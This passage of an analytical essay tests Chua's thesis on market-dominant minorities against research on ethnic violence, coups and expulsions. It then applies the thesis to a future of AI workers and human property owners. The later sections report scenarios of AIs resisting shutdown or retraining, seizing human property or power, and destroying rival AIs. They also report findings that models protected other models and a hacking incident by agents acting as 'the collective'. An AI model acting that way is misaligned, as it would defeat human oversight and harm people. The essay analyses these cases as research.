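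Multiplying the two ratings can give very different countries the same score. A country with severe ethnic tensions (2 out of 6) but no internal conflict (12 out of 12) scores 24 before the reversal, as does a country with no ethnic tensions (6) and a serious internal conflict (4). A country's score can therefore get worse without anyone attacking an ethnic minority. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin got similar worldwide results from each rating separately and from records of civil wars, so their results probably don't depend on the multiplication. But none of these measures identifies the victims. Sierra Leone's civil war would count as violence even though, as Ginsburg notes, it was not aimed at the Lebanese.

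Rwanda and Burundi do not appear in Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin's chart of the ratings, so the African result probably does not depend on one extreme case, the Rwandan genocide. Their absence also means that the test left out the worst disaster the thesis is supposed to explain.

Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin found more violence where corruption was worse, which counts against Chua's suggestion that corruption restrains voters by letting the rich buy protection. But the corruption and violence ratings came from the same publication, and an analyst who is pessimistic about a country may rate it poorly on both.

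The choice of minorities is a bigger problem. Chua's classification matches the Minorities at Risk database in only 66 of the 98 countries. In 31 of the other 32, Chua identifies a market-dominant minority and the database shows none. These 31 include the Philippines and Sierra Leone, two of her main examples. The mismatch arises partly because the database mostly does not count light-skinned elites in Latin America as a minority, and partly because it excludes some groups as too small.

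In Africa the two sources often refer to different groups. Minorities at Risk lists an economically advantaged minority in 17 countries of Sub-Saharan Africa, and in 14 of them every group listed is indigenous. The other three, Namibia, Zimbabwe and South Africa, have Europeans on the list, and only South Africa's entry includes Asians. The database lists the Baganda and the Ankole for Uganda. For Kenya it lists the Kalenjin, President Moi's group, and for Zaire its list includes the Ngbandi, President Mobutu's group. A ruler's own group may owe its wealth to the state, and it has far more to lose from an election than a community of shopkeepers does. The African result is the best statistical support for Chua's thesis, but it mostly concerns indigenous groups rather than the Indians and Lebanese who inspired the thesis.

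Globalization is also an imperfect stand-in for the market reforms in Chua's model, because a government can sell its factories and lift price controls without changing the country's foreign ties much. Foreign embassies and tourists can also increase in a country that hasn't reformed its markets.

### Rich groups, coups and civil wars

In *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy* (2015), the political scientist Christian Houle separately tested Chua's second kind of backlash, against democracy itself. He studied 241 ethnic groups in 71 democracies between 1960 and 2007. He measured how far each group's average income was from the national average, counting a group with half the average the same as a group with double. For many poor countries, he used ownership of goods such as radios, televisions and cars instead of income, because people there earn little of their living in cash.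 He also measured inequality within each group.

Houle expected inequality between groups to endanger democracy mainly when the members of each group had similar incomes. The leaders of a coup need supporters afterwards, and they can please their own group more easily if its members all want the same policies. If the group included both tycoons and clerks, the leaders would have to give up much of what they wanted in order to keep the clerks loyal.

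The data fit this expectation. Among groups with little internal inequality, a large increase in the gap between the group and the national average raised the yearly chance that the group would end democracy from 0.044 percent to 0.66 percent. Among groups with high internal inequality, the same increase lowered the chance from 0.106 percent to 0.027 percent. Rich groups were more likely than poor ones to start a breakdown. These estimates are based on only 43 cases, but Houle found the same pattern when he analyzed whole countries and when he used a different definition of democracy.

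This supports Chua's fear that a rich group may turn against majority rule, but trading minorities are unlikely to do so. Groups with no share of government power were less likely to start a breakdown, probably because a coup requires people inside the army or the cabinet. The Igbo in Nigeria in 1966 and the Mende in Sierra Leone in 1967, two of Houle's examples, had such people. The Chinese of Indonesia and the Indians of Uganda did not, and the Chinese were also divided between a few tycoons and many small traders. Uganda is the second most unequal country in Houle's ranking because its southern and central groups are much richer than its northern ones, not because of its Indians.

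South Africa ranks near the top for inequality between groups, and its white population has some of the lowest internal inequality of any group, yet its democracy has survived. Houle's main test omits South Africa because his main source counts a government as democratic only after power has changed hands through an election.

Research on civil war has also found that wealth can make a group more likely to fight. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War*, combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local wealth. In very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups close to the average. The method suits groups with their own region, as the Slovenes had in Yugoslavia. Such a group can try to secede and keep its wealth, which shopkeepers scattered across a country's towns cannot do. The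 finding also concerns rebellions by rich groups rather than attacks on them.

Kuhn and Weidmann predict that groups with high internal inequality are the most likely to fight, which seems to contradict Houle. Houle attributes the difference to coups needing few people and wars needing many. A group that contains both rich and poor can raise an army because its rich members can pay its poor members, who will serve for little. *The grass is always greener on the other side* (Chen, Beardsley and Weidmann 2025) extends this research to groups that compare themselves with their kin abroad. All these studies are about who takes up arms against a state, which market-dominant minorities seldom do.

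### First elections and minority votes

Studies of elections offer Chua more support. In *Elections and Ethnic Civil War*, Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug (2013) found that ethnic civil war was more likely after elections, especially the first two after a period without any. They also found that large groups were especially likely to fight for control of the government after noncompetitive elections, while competitive elections strongly reduced that risk.

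Ginsburg draws a similar conclusion from older research, which found that violence is worst under governments between dictatorship and democracy. He cites the political scientist Demet Yalcin Mousseau, who put the probability of extreme political violence at 20 to 25 percent in semi-democracies and at 14 percent in highly democratic, ethnically diverse countries. A dictatorship that holds its first elections usually passes through this middle stage, so Chua has reason to worry about the transition. But the danger does not depend on a rich minority. Ginsburg also cites Ted Gurr's finding that new ethnic conflicts became less common after 1994, although elections and market reforms were still spreading.

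Steven Wilkinson's *Votes and Violence* (2004), a study of Hindu-Muslim riots in India, examines why elections sometimes protect a minority. Wilkinson argues that politicians in a closely contested town may gain from a riot, because fear can unite Hindu voters behind a Hindu party. But state governments command the police, and police can usually stop a riot if their superiors want them to. Whether a state government wants to stop it depends on whether it needs Muslim votes, now or in a future coalition.

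The number of parties matters because a minority's votes count for more when the majority is divided. Suppose a minority casts 12 percent of the votes. If one party can win 50 percent of the vote from the majority alone, it can ignore the minority. If four parties have 22 percent each, the minority can decide which of them comes first, and a party that lets members of the minority be killed risks losing the election. Competition for votes can therefore protect a minority, instead of leading to the ethnic outbidding that Chua describes, if the majority is divided and the minority is large enough to matter. India's Muslims and Malaysia's Chinese are large enough, but Kenya's Asians are so few that their money is worth more to a politician than their votes.

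### Governments that expel people

Expulsion is one of the outcomes Chua fears, and records of it are better than records of ethnic violence in general. Garrity (2022), in *Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset*, covers the years from 1900 to 2020. Meghan Garrity, a political scientist, counts cases in which a government removes an ethnic, racial, religious or national group as a group, without examining individual cases. She found 139 of them, which removed more than 30 million people in all, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Why Do Mass Expulsions Still Happen?*

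In an article for Good Authority, Garrity classifies the governments that expelled people. About 46 percent were anocracies, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, 37 percent were authoritarian, including Idi Amin's, and 17 percent were democratic. The large share of anocracies is not enough to show that half-finished democratization is dangerous, because these percentages do not give the risk under each kind of government. If 46 percent of all governments since 1900 had been anocracies, anocracies would have been no more likely than others to expel people. An anocracy may also be moving away from democracy, or not changing at all.

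Rich minorities were not the usual victims of expulsion either. Garrity's examples of groups that governments expelled more than once are Mexicans in the United States, Haitians in the Dominican Republic and Congolese in Angola, all mostly poor migrants. In her dissertation, *Disorderly And Inhumane* (2022), she identifies four clusters of motives: fear that a group is loyal to an enemy, anti-colonialism, nativism, and reprisal or counterinsurgency. She argues that scholars have paid too much attention to war and too little to governments that see a group as an economic threat. Her account can include cases like Uganda's, but as one type among several.

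Garrity also addressed the selection problem by pairing governments that had similar motives but made different choices. She concluded that a government's allies, the victims' home country and international pressure could each enable or deter an expulsion. This helps explain why Kenya relied on licensing while Uganda used soldiers. Kenya's government depended on Britain for money and military support, so it had more to lose by sending Britain tens of thousands of refugees. Chua's conditions concern domestic politics and leave out foreign governments, which can matter a great deal to a minority with foreign passports.

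### Thailand and other quiet cases

Ginsburg's best counterexample is Thailand, where people of Chinese descent have long dominated business. In 1997 the country adopted a more democratic constitution and, at about the same time, carried out economic reforms. By Chua's reasoning, a backlash should have followed, but Ginsburg saw none when he wrote several years later. Chua attributes the lack of ethnic division to earlier Thai governments, which forced the Chinese to assimilate. Ginsburg answers that autocracy made relations worse and that markets and democracy helped integrate the Chinese.

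Later events support only part of his reading. In 2001 Thai voters elected Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire of Chinese descent who had promised cheap health care and debt relief for farmers. The army overthrew him in 2006. In 2014 a court removed his sister Yingluck as prime minister, and within a month the army overthrew what remained of her government. So Thailand's democracy was much less secure than Ginsburg's account suggests. Thaksin and Yingluck drew much of their support from poor voters in the north and northeast, while many of their opponents were middle-class residents of Bangkok.

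Thailand had the conflict between rich and poor that Chua expects, but without the ethnic division that is supposed to make it so dangerous. Chua could describe the coups as a rich minority's backlash against democracy, because many of the Bangkok protesters who wanted Thaksin's allies out were of Chinese descent. In 2008 some wore shirts that proclaimed their Chinese ancestry and their love of Thailand. But Thaksin, whom the poor had elected, was also of Chinese descent, and he was richer than almost any of the protesters.

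The coups also weaken Ginsburg's claim that democracy was responsible for good relations. If elections had been protecting the Chinese, the minority should have been in more danger under military rule after 2006 and 2014, but no anti-Chinese campaign followed. Assimilation had begun long before 1997. Thai governments, like Suharto's, restricted Chinese schools and encouraged local names, but Thais of Chinese descent could rise in the civil service, the army and politics, unlike Chinese Indonesians under Suharto. By the time Thailand democratized, few voters saw the minority as outsiders, so the country did not meet Chua's first condition. Thailand therefore does little to refute her thesis, but it is good evidence that a minority's economic lead can outlast hostility toward it.

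Ginsburg's other cases without a backlash vary in strength. Mongolia's communist government expelled the Chinese, but they have met more tolerance since communism fell. In Latin America he knew of no mass violence against the Lebanese, whether under dictatorships or during elections and market reforms. Ecuador is an unusually hard test, because a poor indigenous movement helped remove a president from this rich minority but did not turn on the minority itself. In 2000 the country's main indigenous organization and a group of junior officers forced out President Jamil Mahuad, who was of Lebanese descent. Houle counts this among the breakdowns in which ethnic inequality played a part, and reports that the organization's demands were largely about distribution.

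In Myanmar, by contrast, there was mass violence, but against a different group from the one the thesis points to. Chua lists the Chinese as the country's market-dominant minority. After military rulers began to open the country's politics and economy in 2011, Buddhist monks led campaigns against Muslims and urged people to boycott Muslim shops. In 2017 the army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly poor Muslim people, into Bangladesh. *Democratization and Religious Nationalist Mobilization Against a Small Minority* (2026) examines when democratization gives clergy a reason to spread hatred of a small, unarmed group. The boycotts suggest that trade mattered to some of the monks' followers, but the Rohingya had little wealth to take, and the soldiers who expelled them were not accountable to voters.

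## The dispute over whether AI workers would respect human owners' property

The Chinese of Indonesia and the Indians of East Africa made their living by doing work that other people wanted done. A newer argument concerns owners who would do no such work. Several writers on artificial intelligence imagine a world in which AI workers, meaning AI systems that do productive work with little supervision, run nearly the whole economy while people live on what they own. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, describes such a world in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. In his scenario, AIs of many kinds do almost all the work by about 2100, after decades of working alongside people because they were better at some tasks and worse at others. The AIs earn wages, hold property and sign contracts. People own land and companies, including companies that make AIs, but they do not own the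 AIs.

People in this world are rentiers, living on income from property rather than work. Some writers ask whether AIs would seize that property, and others ask whether people could keep a large share of the world's wealth even if nobody stole anything.

### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson made an early case that human owners would be safe. He thinks people should care more about whether robots respect their property than about how strong the robots are or what values they hold. He thinks his students missed this when most of them said they wanted weak, short-lived robots that would rank below people. So did experts at a workshop, who accepted powerful robots but insisted on giving them the right values. Hanson compares the choice to moving abroad. Someone who has to move looks for a place where he can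 prosper without fear of theft, and doesn't seek out a country of sickly people or study surveys of the residents' values. Once robots far surpass people, the choice becomes more like choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mostly needs the locals to respect his property. Hanson expects that even a modest income would buy a comfortable life in a vastly richer world.

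This argument depends on AIs using the same law among themselves that they use with people. An AI that wanted to rob people would then have to break rules that also protect its own savings. But real retirees are also protected because the people around them have ageing parents and expect to grow old, and because retirees can usually vote. AIs may not have any of these reasons to be considerate.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that AIs that wanted people to be happy would be far better than AIs that merely traded with them. It compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of living in one devoted to pleasing you. This is a good reason to try to give AIs those values, but a shared law would still be useful if the attempt failed.

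Some supporters of giving AIs a stake in existing law prefer to compare humans to pensioners who live on taxes. An American with a good salary gives up about a fifth of it to support old people he has never met. He pays because he would be worse off as an outlaw or an emigrant, and AIs might accept a moderate tax for the same reason. Humans would also start with bargaining power, since they own the chips and factories that AI businesses need.

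The difficulty comes when that bargaining power is gone. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes a common worry that a state might stop supporting citizens whose work had become almost worthless. Democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers. Epoch AI considers giving citizens more direct control over capital so that they wouldn't have to rely on a government payment, but they would still need AIs to respect their ownership.

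### Peace through trade

Trade could give AIs a reason to respect human owners' property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein begin with today's law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI can pursue its goals only by resisting. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with invented payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace.

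Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then sell people a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack would be worth 5,000 to the attacker. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more from trade than it could have won by attacking. Trade therefore gives both sides a good reason to avoid war, but peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack should attack first.

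The calculation also assumes that the parties are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. This is too optimistic, because if each exchange counted for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than a surprise attack. The problem may be small in practice, since frequent trade would make the discount on each exchange tiny, but it would be more serious if the trade were about to end.

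People therefore need something they can keep selling. If they have only land and machines to offer, the trade stops when AIs have bought what they want. People could sell their labor for longer, even if AIs did every job better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people can do the work without using those chips.

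But people need energy. If energy were scarce and AIs used less of it than human workers did, hiring people would be wasteful. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They say their proposal cannot keep people safe in the long run unless human labour remains valuable to AIs.

Their evidence includes Jha's study of Indian ports, but the peace there depended on arrangements that had taken centuries to develop. The moneylenders of the Russian Empire fit their argument less well, because mutually profitable dealings stopped protecting the moneylenders once a crisis put future business in doubt.

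### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AIs, to protect themselves, would leave even idle owners alone. The argument does not assume that AIs will want human labour. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. An AI with savings would reason the same way, because if AIs could rob people today, stronger AIs might rob it later. Even an AI sure of its own safety would suffer if its suppliers were afraid.

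Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and took grain from the peasants, as evidence of what happens when property becomes insecure. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Civil war caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks were also attacking private property in general, whereas AIs might take only humans' property.

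The argument works only if AIs believe that robbing people would endanger other AIs. That belief would be false if they could agree on a boundary that protected AIs but not people. Assadi considers three such boundaries.

The first would protect the property of a single AI so powerful that it needed nobody else. Such an AI would have no reason to worry about setting a precedent. Assadi thinks one could arise if AIs rapidly improved their own software, but he gives that only a 5 to 10 percent chance, partly because the AIs would have to work with existing chips.

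AIs might instead protect only those that were exceptionally good at cooperating. Assadi replies that even very intelligent AIs would keep secrets and make promises they could not guarantee, so they would still need property law among themselves. He adds that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though the man could not understand how Amazon organizes itself.

The remaining possibility is that AIs would protect only the property of other AIs. Assadi answers that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that working together in the same organizations would weaken the division between people and AIs. He adds that denying AIs any rights would deepen it, and cites Haiti, where the first ruler after a successful slave revolt ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

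*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an earlier essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument but sees the main danger in a clear boundary between groups. If everyone can tell who will be robbed and who won't, those who won't be have no reason to fear being next. The essay therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and robot-human combinations, and warns against separate laws for people and machines. This conflicts with part of Salib and Goldstein's plan, which would deny AIs the right to reproduce or improve themselves freely and would impose special reporting duties on them. Such rules might make AIs less dangerous, but they might also remind everyone that AIs are a separate group, as Suharto's citizenship certificates did with Chinese Indonesians.

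### Cutting out those who produce nothing

Filan proposes a boundary that Assadi's essay does not consider, between those who produce something and those who do not. Property rights are useful because they encourage people to work, invest and cooperate. If humans no longer did anything useful, AIs could take their property and still protect everyone who produced something, so a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened.

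Assadi's best reply is that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete. Suppose weak AIs have saved some money. When better models replace them, they will be in the same position as people, with property to protect but no longer useful. They would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that strips the useless of their property. This reply is persuasive as long as AI progress continues and old AIs cannot upgrade themselves. Filan thinks AIs may be much easier to upgrade than people, since engineers can design them for it.

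Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagines a workforce made up of 60 percent the best possible AIs and 40 percent weaker ones. Assadi answers that if the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay, which could cost more than the robbery was worth. Filan points out that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Human conquerors cannot copy themselves onto captured land, so conquest might tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that simple work may always suit small, cheap models.

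The behaviour of people who study AI risk provides some evidence about whether fear of stronger successors makes anyone kinder. They know that AIs may one day surpass them, so by Assadi's logic they have a reason to treat weaker creatures well. Filan's impression is that they are more often vegetarian than other people, but that most still eat meat. Assadi responds that animals do not respect one another's lives or property, so people who eat them break no shared rule. The difference is real, but Filan's example still suggests that a distant fear may have little influence on behaviour.

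Filan also worries about a chain reaction. If each of many AIs has a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property, and one theft makes the next more likely, the property system could collapse even though no AI gains by destroying it. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would steal is about 39 percent. Assadi finds this concerning but hopes that AIs would police one another.

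A more basic limit is that Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation. He contrasts two American policies towards Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted to pressure them into modern farming and then acquire the land they no longer needed, perhaps nine-tenths of it. Andrew Jackson broke agreements and drove them out. Assadi thinks Jackson's policy was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. He considers Jefferson's policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. AIs that followed a similar policy could take most of what people own.

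Salib and Goldstein illustrate why with a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so neither should accept less in a peaceful deal. If AIs had a 99 percent chance of winning, they could expect about 79 percent, and people less than 1 percent. Peace would still make sense for both, but people would be in no position to refuse a deal that left them with very little.

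Assadi also has to explain why anyone would build an AI that could keep its wages. He expects companies to train AIs that choose to hand over much of their pay, which would give the companies a commercial reason to make AIs loyal. Filan objects that a company able to do that could train an AI to do whatever the company wanted, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi answers that the values of later AIs may drift from those of the first ones, and people will then need protection that does not depend on loyalty. He told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction might be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

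### What happened to landed aristocracies

People could also lose their position without any theft. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares human owners to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents in most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from it. Within one or two centuries they had lost most or all of their importance, violently in some countries and peacefully in others.

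Millidge gives several reasons why human owners could lose wealth and control in an AI economy. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways, and AI may likewise create kinds of capital that do not exist yet. Investors cannot protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders cannot invest in. A landlord also cannot tell how much a factory on his land will earn, so he charges too little rent and the industrialist keeps the difference. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so people might still own an AI-run company on paper long after they had stopped controlling it.

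These losses accumulate. Suppose people own everything at first and the economy then doubles ten times. Each time, existing owners receive half of the new wealth in proportion to what they hold, and new AI businesses keep the other half. People end up nearly 58 times richer, but their share of all wealth falls from 100 percent to about 6 percent. Millidge likewise expects people to live much better while losing control of the future.

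The result depends heavily on how much wealth goes to newcomers. If existing owners received 99 percent of the new wealth in the same example, people would still hold about 95 percent of the total after ten doublings. This weakens Millidge's argument that people would lose their position unless they captured all the gains, since losing even 1 percent each time adds up. His historical evidence is stronger. He thinks established owners have usually captured less than half of new wealth.

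Readers on LessWrong disputed the essay's comparison with European nobles. One said that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had 3 or 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, far more than the few British peers people think of today. The best objection is that if people knew how to make AIs reliably devoted to their owners, aristocrats would in effect have industrialists and managers working only for them, and would lose little of their wealth. Millidge's argument therefore depends on AIs that earn and save for themselves.

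Assadi would let AIs form independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He agrees that AIs will come to own most property, but thinks people can live safely on the rest. Millidge would ban such populations. The two disagree about whether a shrinking human share is acceptable and whether a ban could last, though Millidge also doubts it could last forever.

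In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments worldwide tax capital heavily. He and Millidge disagree about how much established owners can keep. If Trammell is right, those who most want to take the owners' property may be other humans rather than AIs, as one of the LessWrong readers also suggested.

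AIs with votes could legally take human owners' property. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs can multiply as easily as someone can copy a file, so they could soon outnumber people and tax human wealth away. The simplest reply is to let AIs own property but not vote, as many countries do with foreign companies. Hanson had already conceded that newcomers to a democracy might overturn the law that earlier residents depend on.

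### The missing comparison with rich minorities

None of these writers compares human owners to a market-dominant minority. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* comes close when it discusses how well the law protects hated ethnic and religious minorities, and one of its imaginary examples is a law that lets people steal from the Lebanese. It concludes, without looking into the matter closely, that such groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but it does not consider whether wealth makes them less safe.

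Salib and Goldstein use a historical case of this kind, but with the roles reversed, to show why AIs need legal protection from people. In Portugal, the Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover money they had lent to the prisoners, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The case also supports Assadi's claim that an attack on one group's property can frighten others, though the damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition.

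Rich minorities are a harder test for Assadi's argument than the cases he chose. He argues that the worst expropriations usually involved groups that did not share a legal system, such as the British settlers and native people of Tasmania. Uganda's Asians had lived under the same government as their African neighbours for decades, and Amin still took their businesses. African traders had good reason to fear being next, since his officials went on to punish many of them too, yet the expulsion remained popular after his fall. Assadi could reply that AIs would foresee the consequences better than people did, but his argument would then depend on that foresight as well as on AIs having property to lose.

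## Whether AI workers and human owners would meet the thesis's conditions

When Chua's thesis is applied to AI, human owners correspond to Indonesia's Chinese and AI workers to the poor majority. The thesis predicts a backlash only if her six conditions hold for these two groups, and whether several of them hold depends on the date. At the end of 2026, companies own AIs, which have no property of their own. In the world that Filan imagines for about 2100, AIs do almost all the work, earn wages and hold property, while people live on what they own.

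### Whether AIs act as a group

The line between people and AIs is sharper than most ethnic lines, because nobody has a parent on each side or can cross it by changing their name. The main unclear case is a digital copy of a human brain, which Filan would count as human even though it would run on a computer.

It is less clear that people would be the smaller group. They would be a minority if every running copy of an AI counts separately. But a few companies produce the leading models, and if all copies of a model count as one AI, people would remain the majority by far. The right way to count depends on whether the copies have separate aims and savings or act as one.

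Chua's thesis also requires the majority to see the rich group as outsiders. Several recent experiments have tested whether language models, the systems behind today's AI workers, favour their own kind. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models picked the model-written version more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points for products.

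That could be loyalty or taste. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to check whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and an effect of 5 points would almost certainly have been detected. So the models share a liking for a style. A person who has a model write the advertisement would benefit from it too, and Laurito and colleagues expect models to favour AI-assisted people as well as AI agents. Discrimination of this kind would hurt people who don't use AI rather than people in general.

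Favoring AI as a subject is even weaker evidence of loyalty. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that giving a job an AI-related title raised the salary models predicted for it by about 10 percent, but a human would earn that salary.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested group loyalty more directly. It gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels on the participants, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. This rose to 17.4 percent when the participants were labelled as AIs. It was 11.8 percent when they were labelled as humans, which was not a statistically detectable change. The models therefore gave slightly more weight to answers from other AIs, without giving less to answers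 from people.

The models did discount answers from AIs in rival groups. When the wrong answer came from a different family of models, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. When it came from "Group Green" and the model had been arbitrarily assigned to "Group Blue", the rate fell to 4.2 percent. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 64 AI agents that divided points between members of two groups. The agents favoured their own group when both groups were AIs, but treated the groups alike when told the other was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a norm of fairness towards people, which applies only while an agent believes it is dealing with a person.

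Some behaviour outside such games looks more like solidarity. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model it evaluated acted to protect another model in some tests. Soffer and colleagues also mention a 2026 hacking incident in which agents working together called themselves "the collective". The evaluation group METR investigated the incident that August.

These findings suggest that AIs form groups easily, on almost any basis, and that the division between people and AIs is not yet the one that affects them most. This supports Assadi's argument that AIs would not unite against people. But AIs could also form groups around a new division, and the experiments involved short exchanges with nothing of value at stake. It is therefore unclear whether AIs would see human owners as outsiders, either now or in Filan's world.

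### Ownership and open markets

Humans own nearly everything in 2026, but most of them own very little. The richest tenth of adults hold roughly three-quarters of the world's private wealth, and the poorer half hold almost none. The label "human owners" therefore misdescribes most people, just as figures about tycoons misdescribed Chinese shopkeepers. If AIs did all the work, people without land or shares would not be rentiers and would have to live on tax-funded support or charity. Hostility to rich minorities has usually hurt their poorer members most, so hostility to human owners might harm these people even though they own almost nothing.

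Chua's condition also requires that open markets maintain or widen the group's lead. Human owners could lose their lead under open competition, as Chua thought Kazakhstan's Russians might. Both Millidge and Assadi expect the human share of wealth to shrink if AIs can keep their earnings. But if AIs can't own anything, everything they produce goes to the people who own them, and the lead grows with the economy.

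People therefore meet this condition in 2026 but would probably fail it in Filan's world, where AIs have property rights. Failing it would not make them safe. Many of Zanzibar's Arab landowners were already in decline when the revolution came, but they still had estates worth dividing.

### Poverty and grievance

Poverty leads to a backlash because people want things they cannot have, so the fact that AIs receive no wages in 2026 does not by itself make them poor in the sense that matters to Chua. Assadi told Filan that giving property rights to current models makes no sense, because such rights suit AIs whose desires stay fairly consistent across situations. An AI without lasting desires has no use for wages and no reason to resent someone else's wealth.

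*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment that looked for signs of discontent in 3,680 sessions with models from three companies. In each session, the model played "Worker C" in a team that summarized technical documents. In half the sessions the manager soon accepted the work, and in the other half the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and whether the model was threatened with replacement. The model then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

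The repeated rejections made models question the legitimacy of the system they worked in more strongly, by about 2 to 5 percent of the scale. For example, they agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for their successors, and successors who read notes from the grinding sessions expressed similar doubts even though their own work was easy. This matters because an AI normally forgets a task once it ends, and a grievance that nobody remembers could not grow into a political movement.

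The pay result is the most relevant to Chua's thesis. Some models learned that a worker operated by a human had received a disproportionate share of the credits, a small version of the inequality she describes. Neither this nor any other pay arrangement made much difference, and neither did a rude manager. The models objected more to pointless work than to other workers receiving greater rewards.

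The researchers think the models were playing a role, since their training data contain many complaints by human workers. Some of the models' writing also showed awareness that they were in a study. The finding is still relevant, because an AI that acts out a grievance could do damage. But the effect was small, the models only expressed opinions, and nobody tested whether those opinions changed how well the models worked.

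In Filan's world AIs would have lasting goals, so they could be poor. Whether they would be depends on who may copy them. Suppose an AI engineer earns $50 an hour and the chips and electricity it runs on cost $2 an hour. Starting another copy would be very profitable, and if anyone may do so, copies will multiply until the wage falls close to $2. AIs would then earn little more than their upkeep and pay most of their wages to the owners of chips and power stations, many of whom might be human. Their position would resemble that of the Africans in Durban who rented their shacks from Indian landlords. If AIs could limit copying, they could save, as Assadi expects. The condition is undecided in both periods.

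### AI personhood, property and votes

American law does not recognize AIs as persons with rights. Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes, and it passed by votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AIs had no rights before these laws, so their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing any later.

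The four enacted laws may leave AIs one way to control property, which is to run a company. A company is a legal person, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws do not address whether AI agents may run one. Newer bills would close this gap. An Ohio bill would bar AIs from serving as officers or directors, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. A Missouri bill would also bar them from owning real estate, intellectual property or financial accounts, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives.

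Europe has become more cautious too. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving AI the status of "electronic personality", but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that more recent reports and declarations warn against treating AI as if it were human.

Filan's world requires only that AIs have the right to own property and make contracts. A government could grant these rights without giving AIs the vote, as it does for companies, so AIs need not gain political power there either.

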